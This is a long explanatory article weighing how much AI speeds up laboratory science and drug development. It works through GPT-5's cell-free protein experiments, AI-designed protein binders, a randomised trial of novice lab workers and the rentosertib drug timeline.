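An error of 88 °C can still add another day of heating. A failed run shows only that the reaction needs more heat or more time, and a successful one doesn't show how much cooler the furnace could have been. If the reaction starts somewhere between 200 °C and 1,100 °C, a laboratory may need four runs to find that temperature to within 100 °C, even if it halves the remaining range each time. A furnace that records the reaction during steady heating could find it in one run.

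## Language models at the laboratory bench

The Bayesian optimisation in most self-driving laboratories works only from the variables and results people give it. A language model can also draw on published research and suggest ingredients nobody had listed. An early example, Coscientist (2023), combined language models with internet searches, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks, according to King.

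In a much larger test, OpenAI connected GPT-5, a language model it released in August 2025, to an automated laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. DNA is added to lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, which include the machinery that builds proteins. The mixture also needs salts, amino acids, an energy source and other ingredients. Changing one ingredient can alter the effect of another, so good recipes are hard to find by intuition. The team made a green fluorescent protein in its tests because its brightness shows how much protein a reaction has produced.

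### From a design to a filled plate

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how a design became an experiment:

1. GPT-5 proposed 78 mixtures for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each mixture filled four wells, and the remaining wells were for controls and calibration.
2. GPT-5 wrote the design as a structured data file, and a program checked it. The program rejected designs with the wrong layout, missing controls, ingredients that were not in stock or volumes that were not allowed.
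3. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted file into instructions for the individual machines.
4. Robots dispensed the liquids and carried the plate to an incubator, usually for 20 hours.
5. An instrument measured the glow, and software returned the protein yields to GPT-5 for the next round.

GPT-5 chose what went into the wells, but Ginkgo's staff had already written the procedures for running the machines. The team requested twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the checks. Two of the 480 plates run in the main experiment had basic design errors. One exceeded the planned volume of liquid, and in the other, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars. This 0.4% error rate excludes the faulty designs that the checks had already removed.

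### Six rounds and 36,000 mixtures

| Round | Plates | Mixtures with results | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results to learn from |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | More ingredients to choose from |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, the paper describing the best existing recipe, new DNA and better lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 4 |
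| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | New method of scoring designs |

The rows add up to 28,008 mixtures, but Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 for the six rounds. The better-known figure of 36,000 is for the whole project, which used more than 580 plates and took six months. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that all 36,000 tests took two months, but according to the preprint, the last three rounds alone took that long.

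Scientific American reports that GPT-5 took about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments. The last three rounds took about 20 days each, so GPT-5's work was a small part of the schedule. If people had needed a week for the same work, each round would have taken about 27 days, which makes the project speed-up about 1.35. Nobody timed a human team, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

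People did much of the remaining work. They prepared the DNA and lysate, loaded the machines and ran the final tests by hand. They also fixed problems that GPT-5 noticed. In its notes on the first round, GPT-5 pointed out that the yields of four wells with the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 asked for so many new ingredients that the team had it rank them, and then bought the ones that were for sale.

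### Where the 40% saving came from

The benchmark was a recipe that Michael Jewett's group at Stanford University had published as a preprint in August 2025. The measure of success was the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein made per litre

For the benchmark, this is $1,676 / 2.4, or $698 per gram. GPT-5's best recipe made 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which is 40% less. A litre of that mixture therefore cost about $1,283. The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving:

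| Change, applied in this order | Cost per gram |
|---|---|
| Benchmark recipe | $698 |
| Less lysate and DNA in each litre | $562 |
| Cheaper choice of other ingredients | $535 |
| More protein from each litre | $422 |

A different order would shift the split somewhat, but lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the benchmark's cost, so using less of them is bound to save a lot. GPT-5 doesn't appear to have chosen the lower amounts. The standard set-up contained 25% lysate and 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre, compared with 30% and 8.7 in the benchmark, and all the best recipes kept the standard amounts. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's improved lysate may also have helped.

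Another weakness of the comparison is that Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's cost and yield from the Stanford group's publication instead of testing that recipe with their own lysate and DNA. A side-by-side test would have separated the effect of the recipe from that of the materials.

The $422 figure also comes from small tubes filled by hand, where reactions get more oxygen than in the robots' plates. In a 384-well plate, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the team's estimate of roughly 0.25 for the benchmark. A slightly more expensive recipe, at $430 per gram in tubes, reached 0.72 grams per litre in plates, although its results varied widely. That recipe may be more useful to other automated laboratories, which mostly work with plates.

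The team tried one of its recipes on 12 other proteins. Six were plentiful enough for a standard laboratory test to detect, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Smith and colleagues did not compare these yields with the benchmark's, so nobody knows whether the 40% saving holds for any of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system.

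### The model or the number of reactions

Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the Stanford group had tested 1,231 mixtures. GPT-5 had about 24 times as many attempts in its six rounds. With that many, a much simpler search might also have beaten the benchmark. The GPT-5 team did not run Bayesian optimisation or random selection on the same equipment, so there is no acceleration factor for GPT-5.

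GPT-5's choice of ingredients is the best evidence that it contributed more than volume. Before it had internet access, it suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones, a substitution that was also central to the Stanford recipe. GPT-5 came out less than a week after the Stanford preprint, so it almost certainly hadn't learned the idea there, though it may have drawn on older papers.

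The largest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 got the Stanford preprint, a web browser and data-analysis software, and Ginkgo supplied new DNA and better lysate. The team did not test these changes separately. Jewett told Nature that the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to the Stanford one, and that it is hard to know how much the published work helped.

In a fair test, GPT-5, a Bayesian program and a team of specialists would get the same materials, papers and number of plates. The 36,000 mixtures, with four wells of 20 microlitres each, add up to only about 3 litres, and the ingredients would cost about $5,000 at the benchmark recipe's price. The plates, machine time and staff would probably cost much more.

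### A chemical reaction and new proteins

For its next laboratory project, OpenAI gave the model a less specific goal. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes this work with the company Molecule.one, whose AI system, Maria, operates an automated chemistry laboratory. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to improve one of several important types of reaction. It generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four from the top of the list to test.

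In one proposal, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO to Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and often works poorly with a group of compounds common in medicines. The laboratory ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with a yield above 30%, enough to be useful in practice, rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

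Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand at a larger scale with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield improved for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. This is the best documented of the later results because the improvement held when the equipment and scale changed. Chemists outside the companies reviewed the preprint, but no independent laboratory had repeated the work when OpenAI announced it.

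The project took three months, from the first prompt to sharing the results with outside experts. OpenAI points out that a chemist running three reactions a day would not finish 10,080 in a decade, which is true if the chemist works five days a week. But this compares only throughput. A chemist with the same idea could have tried it on a few dozen pairs of materials within weeks, though they would have learned less about where it fails. The model's main contribution may have been the idea, which the chemists found surprising.

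Anthropic has tested its Claude models on designing protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do in the body. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of Claude used existing design software to produce 1,320 candidates for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the candidates and found that 354 bound, including at least one for each of 14 targets.

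Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound their targets, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The typical figure comes from other projects with different targets, so it is only a rough guide. A closer comparison is available for one target, which 40% of Claude's designs bound, against 3.7% of the entries in an earlier public competition. A higher success rate saves laboratory work as well as design time. At 35%, a team needs to make about three designs for each one that binds, compared with eight at 12.5%.

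Each design session lasted 24 or 48 hours, while the same work can take a specialist weeks. Making and testing the proteins still takes weeks. If design used to take three weeks, and making and testing took another three, cutting design to two days shortens the cycle from 42 days to 23, making it about 1.8 times as fast.

The same article includes a test on chemical analysis, in which the speed-up depends on the baseline. Claude took up to 23 minutes to process two sets of measurements on a single sample in parallel. Anthropic estimates that a chemist needs 30 to 60 minutes, which makes Claude roughly 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast. But the contract laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, and compared with that, Claude was about 250 times as fast. Most of those four days were probably spent waiting, since the laboratory handles samples one at a time and has other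 work.

When the AI works only on a computer, physical testing falls much further behind. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, reports that ElementsClaw, an AI agent from Chinese researchers, screened 2.4 million crystal structures in 28 hours of processor time. It predicted 68,000 superconductors, of which the team had made and confirmed four by July 2026.

### A randomised trial with novices

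Robots did most of the work in the OpenAI projects, but most laboratories still depend on manual work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people with almost no laboratory experience. The team chose tasks relevant to biosecurity because of concern that AI could give untrained people dangerous skills. The result is also relevant to how much a chatbot can help a beginner in an ordinary laboratory.

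The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. A computer randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

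| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task, part of that sequence | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely as the group without it to succeed at the core sequence, the main outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. One more success with AI and one fewer without it would have reversed the result.

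The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better in four of five tasks and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average. The difference in success on that task narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also more likely to get partway through the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

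### Planning help and manual skill

Laboratory work relies partly on tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. People learn this by watching and practising, and find it hard to put into words. A language model can list the steps correctly, but a beginner may still perform one badly and not notice until days later. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

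Beginners also have trouble judging the advice, and may follow a mistake where an expert could spot it or ask a sharper question. In one task, the models often gave wrong details. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

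Manual skill can limit how much AI helps novices. Suppose 40% of novices work out a correct plan, and 15% of those carry it out successfully. Then 6% succeed. If AI gave everyone a correct plan, still only 15% would succeed. That would be a 2.5-fold improvement, which the trial was too small to rule out.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants had access to GPT-5, the model in the Ginkgo experiment, only for the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer factual mistakes, which should help most where wrong details held people back. They might also give better feedback on photographs or live video of someone's work, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the participants who used AI most did no better in the cell culture task than those who used it least, so better models may not help much unless people also learn to use them well. A new trial with current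 models would need either more participants or easier tasks to give a clear answer.

AI can also bypass the need for manual skill by operating the equipment itself. Anthropic is testing a common standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments, which it says cuts the time needed to link them from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to measure how the effect of a substance changes with dose, and finished about three times faster than before. At the drug company Genentech, Claude still lacked some practical sense, and researchers had to explain to it that errors came from foaming samples and not a software bug.

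### What an automated laboratory costs

In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a cloud laboratory for remote customers, with prices starting at $39 per run. Customers don't have to buy robots or learn to operate them, but they do have to share the machines. When the laboratory was busy during the GPT-5 project, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. A delay like this slows the cycle and can change the result.

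Owning the equipment costs much more. Scientific American describes a $1 million system for studying the gut microbes of cattle, run by one automation engineer and one microbiologist. The magazine also reported that in December 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Washington State. But an earlier article in the magazine described a 97-robot Ginkgo laboratory there that will not be ready until 2030, so Wright may have opened a smaller first installation.

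At Ginkgo's lowest price of $39 a run, $47 million would buy about 1.2 million runs, or 330 a day for ten years. A laboratory that needs far fewer would probably do better to rent, unless its experiments require special equipment or materials that it can't ship. The comparison is rough because many runs will cost more, and an owner also has to pay for staff, repairs and ingredients.

Recursion's system in Salt Lake City reaches its very high throughput by repeating one kind of experiment on cells. Ginkgo instead puts each instrument on a separate cart with a robot arm, so staff can rearrange the carts for different work. At a demonstration in February 2026, the laboratory ran dozens of experiments at once, including some that visitors had proposed that morning. This flexibility suits researchers who change their questions often, but they still need tested procedures for the machines. In the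 GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's staff wrote those procedures.

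## Drug development from candidate to human trial

Automated laboratories can test thousands of mixtures in a few weeks, but a new drug also has to be shown to work in people, which takes years of trials. AI has had its clearest effect before those trials, when researchers choose a target and design a molecule to act on it.

### The stages and their usual length

A target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity researchers want to change to treat a disease. Chemists first look for hits, which are compounds that affect the target. They develop the best hits into leads, then refine a lead until it is potent, selective and stable enough to become a preclinical candidate. After safety studies in animals, the company asks a regulator for permission to test the candidate in people.

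| Stage | Usual duration | People tested | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1 year | None | |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 years | None | |
| Lead to preclinical candidate | 2 years | None | |
| Phase I: safety and dose | Several months | 20–100 | About 70% |
| Phase II: first signs of benefit | Several months to 2 years | Up to several hundred | About 33% |
| Phase III: proof of benefit | 1–4 years | 300–3,000 | About 25–30% |

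The discovery times come from Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, and are reported in *AI到底能不能提高药物研发成功率？* (林, 2026). The trial figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Multiplying the three pass rates gives about 6%, or one success for every 16 drugs that enter trials.

### How Insilico found rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best-documented drug for which AI helped find both the target and the molecule. Insilico is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. The two main existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

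*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. In 2019 a program called PandaOmics combined molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. The researchers limited the search to kinases (a family of signalling proteins) that were little studied in this disease and that a small molecule could block. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

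A second program, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would fit a pocket in TNIK. Other scientists had already published the protein's structure, which made this easier. Chemists then made and tested the most promising designs. Early versions bound strongly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the team did more rounds of design and testing.

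Insilico named the result a preclinical candidate in February 2021, about 18 months after it had identified the target. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare this with a usual time of at least five to six years, which makes the step 3.3 to 4 times faster. Insilico's announcement of the Phase III trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026) gives a lower baseline of 2.5 to 4 years as typical for early discovery, which reduces the speed-up to 1.7 to 2.7 times. The stage lengths in the table add up to 4.5 years, which would make the step 3 times faster.

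Insilico reports 31 preclinical candidates, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky project. It says projects took an average of 12 to 18 months, with only 60 to 200 molecules made and tested for each. But no conventional team worked on the same targets for comparison, and each company decides for itself when a compound counts as a candidate.

### Rentosertib in people

| Trial | Dates | People | Outcome |
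|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0, Australia | Began in 2021 | Healthy volunteers | They tolerated a tiny dose of 100 micrograms |
| Phase I, New Zealand | 2021–2022 | 78 healthy volunteers | Mostly mild side effects; no build-up of the drug over 7 days |
| Phase I, China | From 2022 | Healthy volunteers | Similar results |
| Phase IIa, China | April 2023 to August 2024 | 71 patients | Met its safety goal; lung function rose at the highest dose |
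| Phase III, China | From September 2026 | 320 patients planned | Under way |

Insilico says the project took less than 30 months from choosing the target to success in Phase I. That figure probably excludes the Chinese Phase I trial, which has a 2022 registration number and took place while COVID-19 was widespread in China.

In Phase IIa, doctors gave patients a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in the 17 on placebo.

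The groups were small, so these averages are uncertain. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference of 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from about −10 to 250. The drug may well work, but chance could explain the difference.

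Safety is another concern. Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% of those on placebo, according to Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing drug. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events of any cause, compared with three on placebo, although the researchers describe the rates of treatment-related serious events as low and similar across the groups.

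The Phase III trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. Later that month, Ren Feng, the company's co-chief executive, told a forum in Shanghai that staff were "a little nervous" because nobody knows whether the trial will succeed.

### The early saving as a share of the whole project

"Usually AI helps you significantly to accelerate preclinical R&D," the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, also gives the company's planned dates, which run to approval in September 2030. The article prints September 2025 for the first Phase III patient, but this must mean 2026. Together with the dates of the earlier stages,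 the plan gives a full calendar:

| Period | Work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 – February 2021 | Target to candidate | 18 |
| February 2021 – April 2023 | Animal studies, Phase 0, Phase I and preparation for Phase II | 26 |
| April 2023 – August 2024 | Phase IIa | 16 |
| August 2024 – September 2026 | Analysis and preparation for Phase III | 25 |
| September 2026 – December 2029 | Phase III (planned) | 39 |
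| December 2029 – September 2030 | Application and review (planned) | 9 |
| | Total | 133 |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will take just over 11 years. How much longer it would have taken without AI depends on the baseline for discovery:

| Usual time to a candidate | Months saved | Total without the saving | Saving as a share of that total | Project speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–4 years | 12–30 | 145–163 months | 8–18% | 1.1–1.2 |
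| 5–6 years | 42–54 | 175–187 months | 24–29% | 1.3–1.4 |

Saving one to four and a half years is valuable, especially for patients with a disease that kills this quickly. But faster discovery can save little more time, because discovery now takes only 14% of the project. Even finding a candidate instantly would make the project only 1.16 times faster than it is now.

### Roche's 25% claim

Scientific American reports a more modest gain at the Swiss drug company Roche, where AI helped to develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than conventional methods would have. NVIDIA, which supplies Roche's AI computers, makes a narrower claim, that researchers in one programme at Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, "designed" a degrader 25% faster. A degrader makes the cell destroy a harmful protein instead of merely blocking it. Roche's own announcement of the same computing project doesn't include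 the figure.

If the design work would have taken two years and AI cut that by a quarter, it saved six months, or about 4% of a 12-year project. NVIDIA gives no baseline, so nobody outside the companies can check the comparison.

In another Genentech programme, AI helped to produce a backup molecule in seven months instead of more than two years, a speed-up of at least 3.4 times. Companies keep backups in case the first molecule fails, so this one would bring a medicine forward only if that happened, but it could then save more than a year. NVIDIA also says that nearly 90% of Genentech's eligible small-molecule programmes use AI, but it describes the time saved in only two of them, which are unlikely to be typical.

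### Whether AI-derived drugs pass more trials

Finding a candidate faster matters less if the candidate then fails, as most do. So far there is no good evidence that AI-derived drugs do better than conventional ones in Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works. Buntz reports that about 40% of them pass, roughly the same rate as for conventional drugs. Early failures include a cancer drug from Exscientia and a dermatitis drug from BenevolentAI, two of the best-known AI drug companies.

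The comparison also depends on the baseline here. The FDA puts the Phase II pass rate at about 33%, and a speaker at the Shanghai forum put it at 28.9%. A rate of 40% would look like an improvement on either figure. But the estimates probably cover different drugs and years, and few AI-derived drugs have finished Phase II. If AI raised the true pass rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need results from about 190 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Insilico, one of the most productive companies, has permission to test 13 in people.

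As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Nimbus discovered it using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and people disagree about whether that makes it an AI drug. Whether or not it counts as one, its approval would provide little evidence about AI's success rate.

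### Why a higher pass rate could save more time

Each failed drug wastes the time spent on both design and trials. Rentosertib took 3.5 years to get from candidate to the end of Phase IIa. Suppose every drug takes that long, designing one takes 4.5 years by conventional methods or 1.5 with AI, and a team works on one drug at a time until one passes Phase II. The team needs three attempts on average if one drug in three passes, and 1.5 if two in three pass.

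| | One in three passes | Two in three pass |
|---|---|---|
| Design takes 4.5 years | 24 years | 12 years |
| Design takes 1.5 years | 15 years | 7.5 years |

Doubling the pass rate saves 12 years, while making design three times faster saves nine. The pass rate matters even more in practice, because companies don't wait for one drug to fail before starting the next. If a company already has more candidates than it can afford to test, faster design only adds to the backlog. With 30 Phase II trials, it gets ten successes at a pass rate of one in three and 20 at two in three, however quickly it designed the drugs.

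In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding into one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than a Toyota. Pearlman cites the venture capitalist Bruce Booth, who expects an abundance of AI-designed drugs to worsen the industry's productivity problem in the near term.

AI could raise the pass rate by picking better targets. Ren and colleagues note that a wrong target often leads to failure in Phase II years later. They trained PandaOmics on data from before a certain date and checked whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This is a sensible test of whether the program can spot promising ideas early, but it doesn't measure how often a drug aimed at the chosen target will help patients, because companies take up many targets that later fail.

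Predicting that would require a good model of a patient. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told the Shanghai forum that scientists have good computer models of atoms, electrons and proteins but no good ones of people, who all differ. Insilico says it uses a program called inClinico to predict and improve the outcomes of its trials. Ren Feng nevertheless asked the forum whether any AI method could predict a Phase III result before a company commits the money. Training such a method would require data on failures, which companies rarely share.

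### A time model for biomedical research

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up a whole biomedical project instead of the development of one drug. They searched for studies from the five years to March 2025 that reported a concrete speed-up. From the lower group of results, they chose a twofold speed-up for both physical and cognitive work to represent what current AI could deliver as more laboratories adopt it. From the higher group, they chose a 25-fold speed-up for physical work and a 100-fold speed-up for cognitive work to represent the potential of future systems.

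Their formula divides only part of the time by these factors:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

The last term is fixed time, and the formula is Amdahl's law written in months instead of shares.

The example is a 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Of the physical work, 3 months are fixed. With current AI, the project takes

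24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months

and with the most capable future AI it takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project speed-ups are 1.8 and 10. The study also works out the mixed cases, in months:

| | Physical work unchanged | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work unchanged | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
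| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The 3 months of fixed time make up 8% of the original project and 83% of the fastest version, and no further improvement in AI could bring the total below 3 months. The result therefore depends heavily on the amount of fixed time, which the researchers assumed. If all 12 months of physical work were fixed, the project would take 12.2 months even with the best possible AI, a speed-up of about 3 times instead of 10. Hebenstreit and colleagues accept that research on whole animals or people will gain less than work on cells or computers.

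### What the eight experts thought

The study's eight biomedical experts also judged how plausible the top factors would be for their own projects. Most thought the factors too high for the central scientific tasks:

| Task | Factor too high | Factor plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Running experiments | 7 of 8 | Not reported |
| Generating hypotheses | 7 of 8 | Not reported |
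| Ethics approval and permits | Not reported | 4 of 7 |
| Preparing the manuscript | Not reported | 4 of 8 |
| Publication | Not reported | 3 of 8 |

The abstract calls strong acceleration of the publication process plausible, although only three of the eight experts chose that answer. One expert pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. Another had studied the effect of a treatment after three months, and no computer can produce that result sooner. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

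Eight people are far too few to represent biomedical researchers, and all had published in leading journals. Before answering, they saw a table of speed-ups from the literature, which may have raised their estimates. The survey covered only the plausibility of the top factors, so it doesn't test the factor of 2 for current AI.

### Weak points in the acceleration factors

The larger problem is that many of the highest speedup factors describe a single task under good conditions. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. That makes it 75 to 300 times faster at writing a summary, but a biologist also has to decide which findings to trust and what to do next. The researchers averaged each range, so a claim of 150 to 300 times became 225.

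Some of the figures for physical work have little to do with AI. One automated platform cut the time for baking materials from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes, which must have required a different heating process. Another estimate, a speedup of 10 to 100 times, is a projection that combines expected gains from robots, better choice of experiments and continuous operation. The review also cites a doctoral student who reported repeating years of work in one week on a robotic platform.

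The lower factor has better support, but it doesn't measure whole projects either. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite the discovery of rentosertib as a demonstration of it. That project reached a candidate more than twice as fast as their baseline, but the trials that followed had no comparable speedup.

The factor of 100 also applies to ethics approval, which takes 50 to 138 days on average in the cited studies. At 100 times the speed, 138 days would become about 33 hours. To decide that quickly, a committee that meets once a month would have to change how it works, whatever software it used.

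Some of the model's simplifications favour AI, but another may understate its effect. The model assumes that researchers carry out the same experiments as before, only faster. If AI could tell them which experiments to skip, or replace some with simulations, the fixed time would also shrink. The model leaves this out because its developers had no reliable way to estimate it.

### Biology, recruitment and regulation in a trial

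Very little of this model applies directly to Phase III, where most of the time goes to patients. Insilico's plan for rentosertib divides the 48 months from first patient to approval as follows:

| Part | Months | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 | Recruitment |
| Treating the last patient and analysing the results | 13 | Biology, for 12 of the 13 months |
| Preparing the application | 3 | Regulation and paperwork |
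| Review | 6 | Regulation |

The treatment period is fixed at one year. The trial's main measure is the annual rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy. Patients on placebo lost only about 20 millilitres in the 12 weeks of Phase IIa, less than the measurement uncertainty, so a shorter trial might miss a real benefit. It might also miss side effects that take months to appear, which matters because patients may take the drug for years.

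AI might eventually shorten this part by finding an early marker, such as a pattern of proteins in the blood, that predicts the decline over a year. A 12-week trial based on such a marker would save about nine months. But regulators would first want evidence that the marker is reliable, which has to come from long trials. The Phase III trial will collect protein data from its patients, so it could help a later drug more than this one.

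Recruitment takes twice as long as treatment and is easier to change. With about 50 hospitals taking part, each needs to enrol only one patient every four months. The 21 hospitals in Phase IIa enrolled patients at about the same rate. Zhavoronkov told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that Insilico chose China for that trial because it has many patients and enrols them very efficiently. A parallel American trial, planned for 60 patients, was still recruiting when the Chinese results came out.

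Software could search hospital records for people who qualify for a trial and direct recruiters to the most promising hospitals. If this doubled the recruitment rate, it would save 13 months, which is about the lower estimate of the time AI saved in discovery. Doubling the number of hospitals would save as much time without AI, but it would cost much more.

A model that predicts how each patient's disease will progress could also reduce the number of patients needed. If it predicted 20% of the variation in lung decline from patients' records at the start, the trial could reach the same precision with about 256 patients instead of 320, and recruitment would finish about five months sooner.

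In the plan, preparing the application takes three months and regulatory review takes six. AI can draft and check documents, which could shorten the preparation, and NVIDIA says Roche is developing AI tools for regulatory paperwork. The length of the review depends on the regulator's staff and procedures, which a drug company doesn't control.

A company can also save time by leaving out a trial. Insilico went straight from Phase IIa to Phase III in China, skipping the larger Phase IIb trial that often comes between them, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. This could save a year or more, but the saving doesn't come from faster drug design. It also means a four-year programme is based on 12 weeks of data from small groups of patients. If the dose is wrong, Insilico may have to run the Phase IIb trial and then repeat Phase III.

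## Whether more capable AI would remove the physical bottlenecks

Patients in the rentosertib trial will take the drug or a placebo for a year, however good Insilico's software becomes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that such limits exist but expects much more capable AI to get around many of them. In October 2024, he predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. Many chemists, engineers and economists expect much less, because they doubt that better thinking can replace experiments or soon make them faster.

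### Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

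Amodei says even AI this capable would be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence would help them mainly by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

Amodei is more hopeful about biology because its progress depends heavily on a few discoveries, mostly tools such as genome sequencing, new microscopes and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Amodei estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that together these account for more than half of all progress in the field. Amodei thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold with more exceptionally talented researchers. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests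 they come from skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once.

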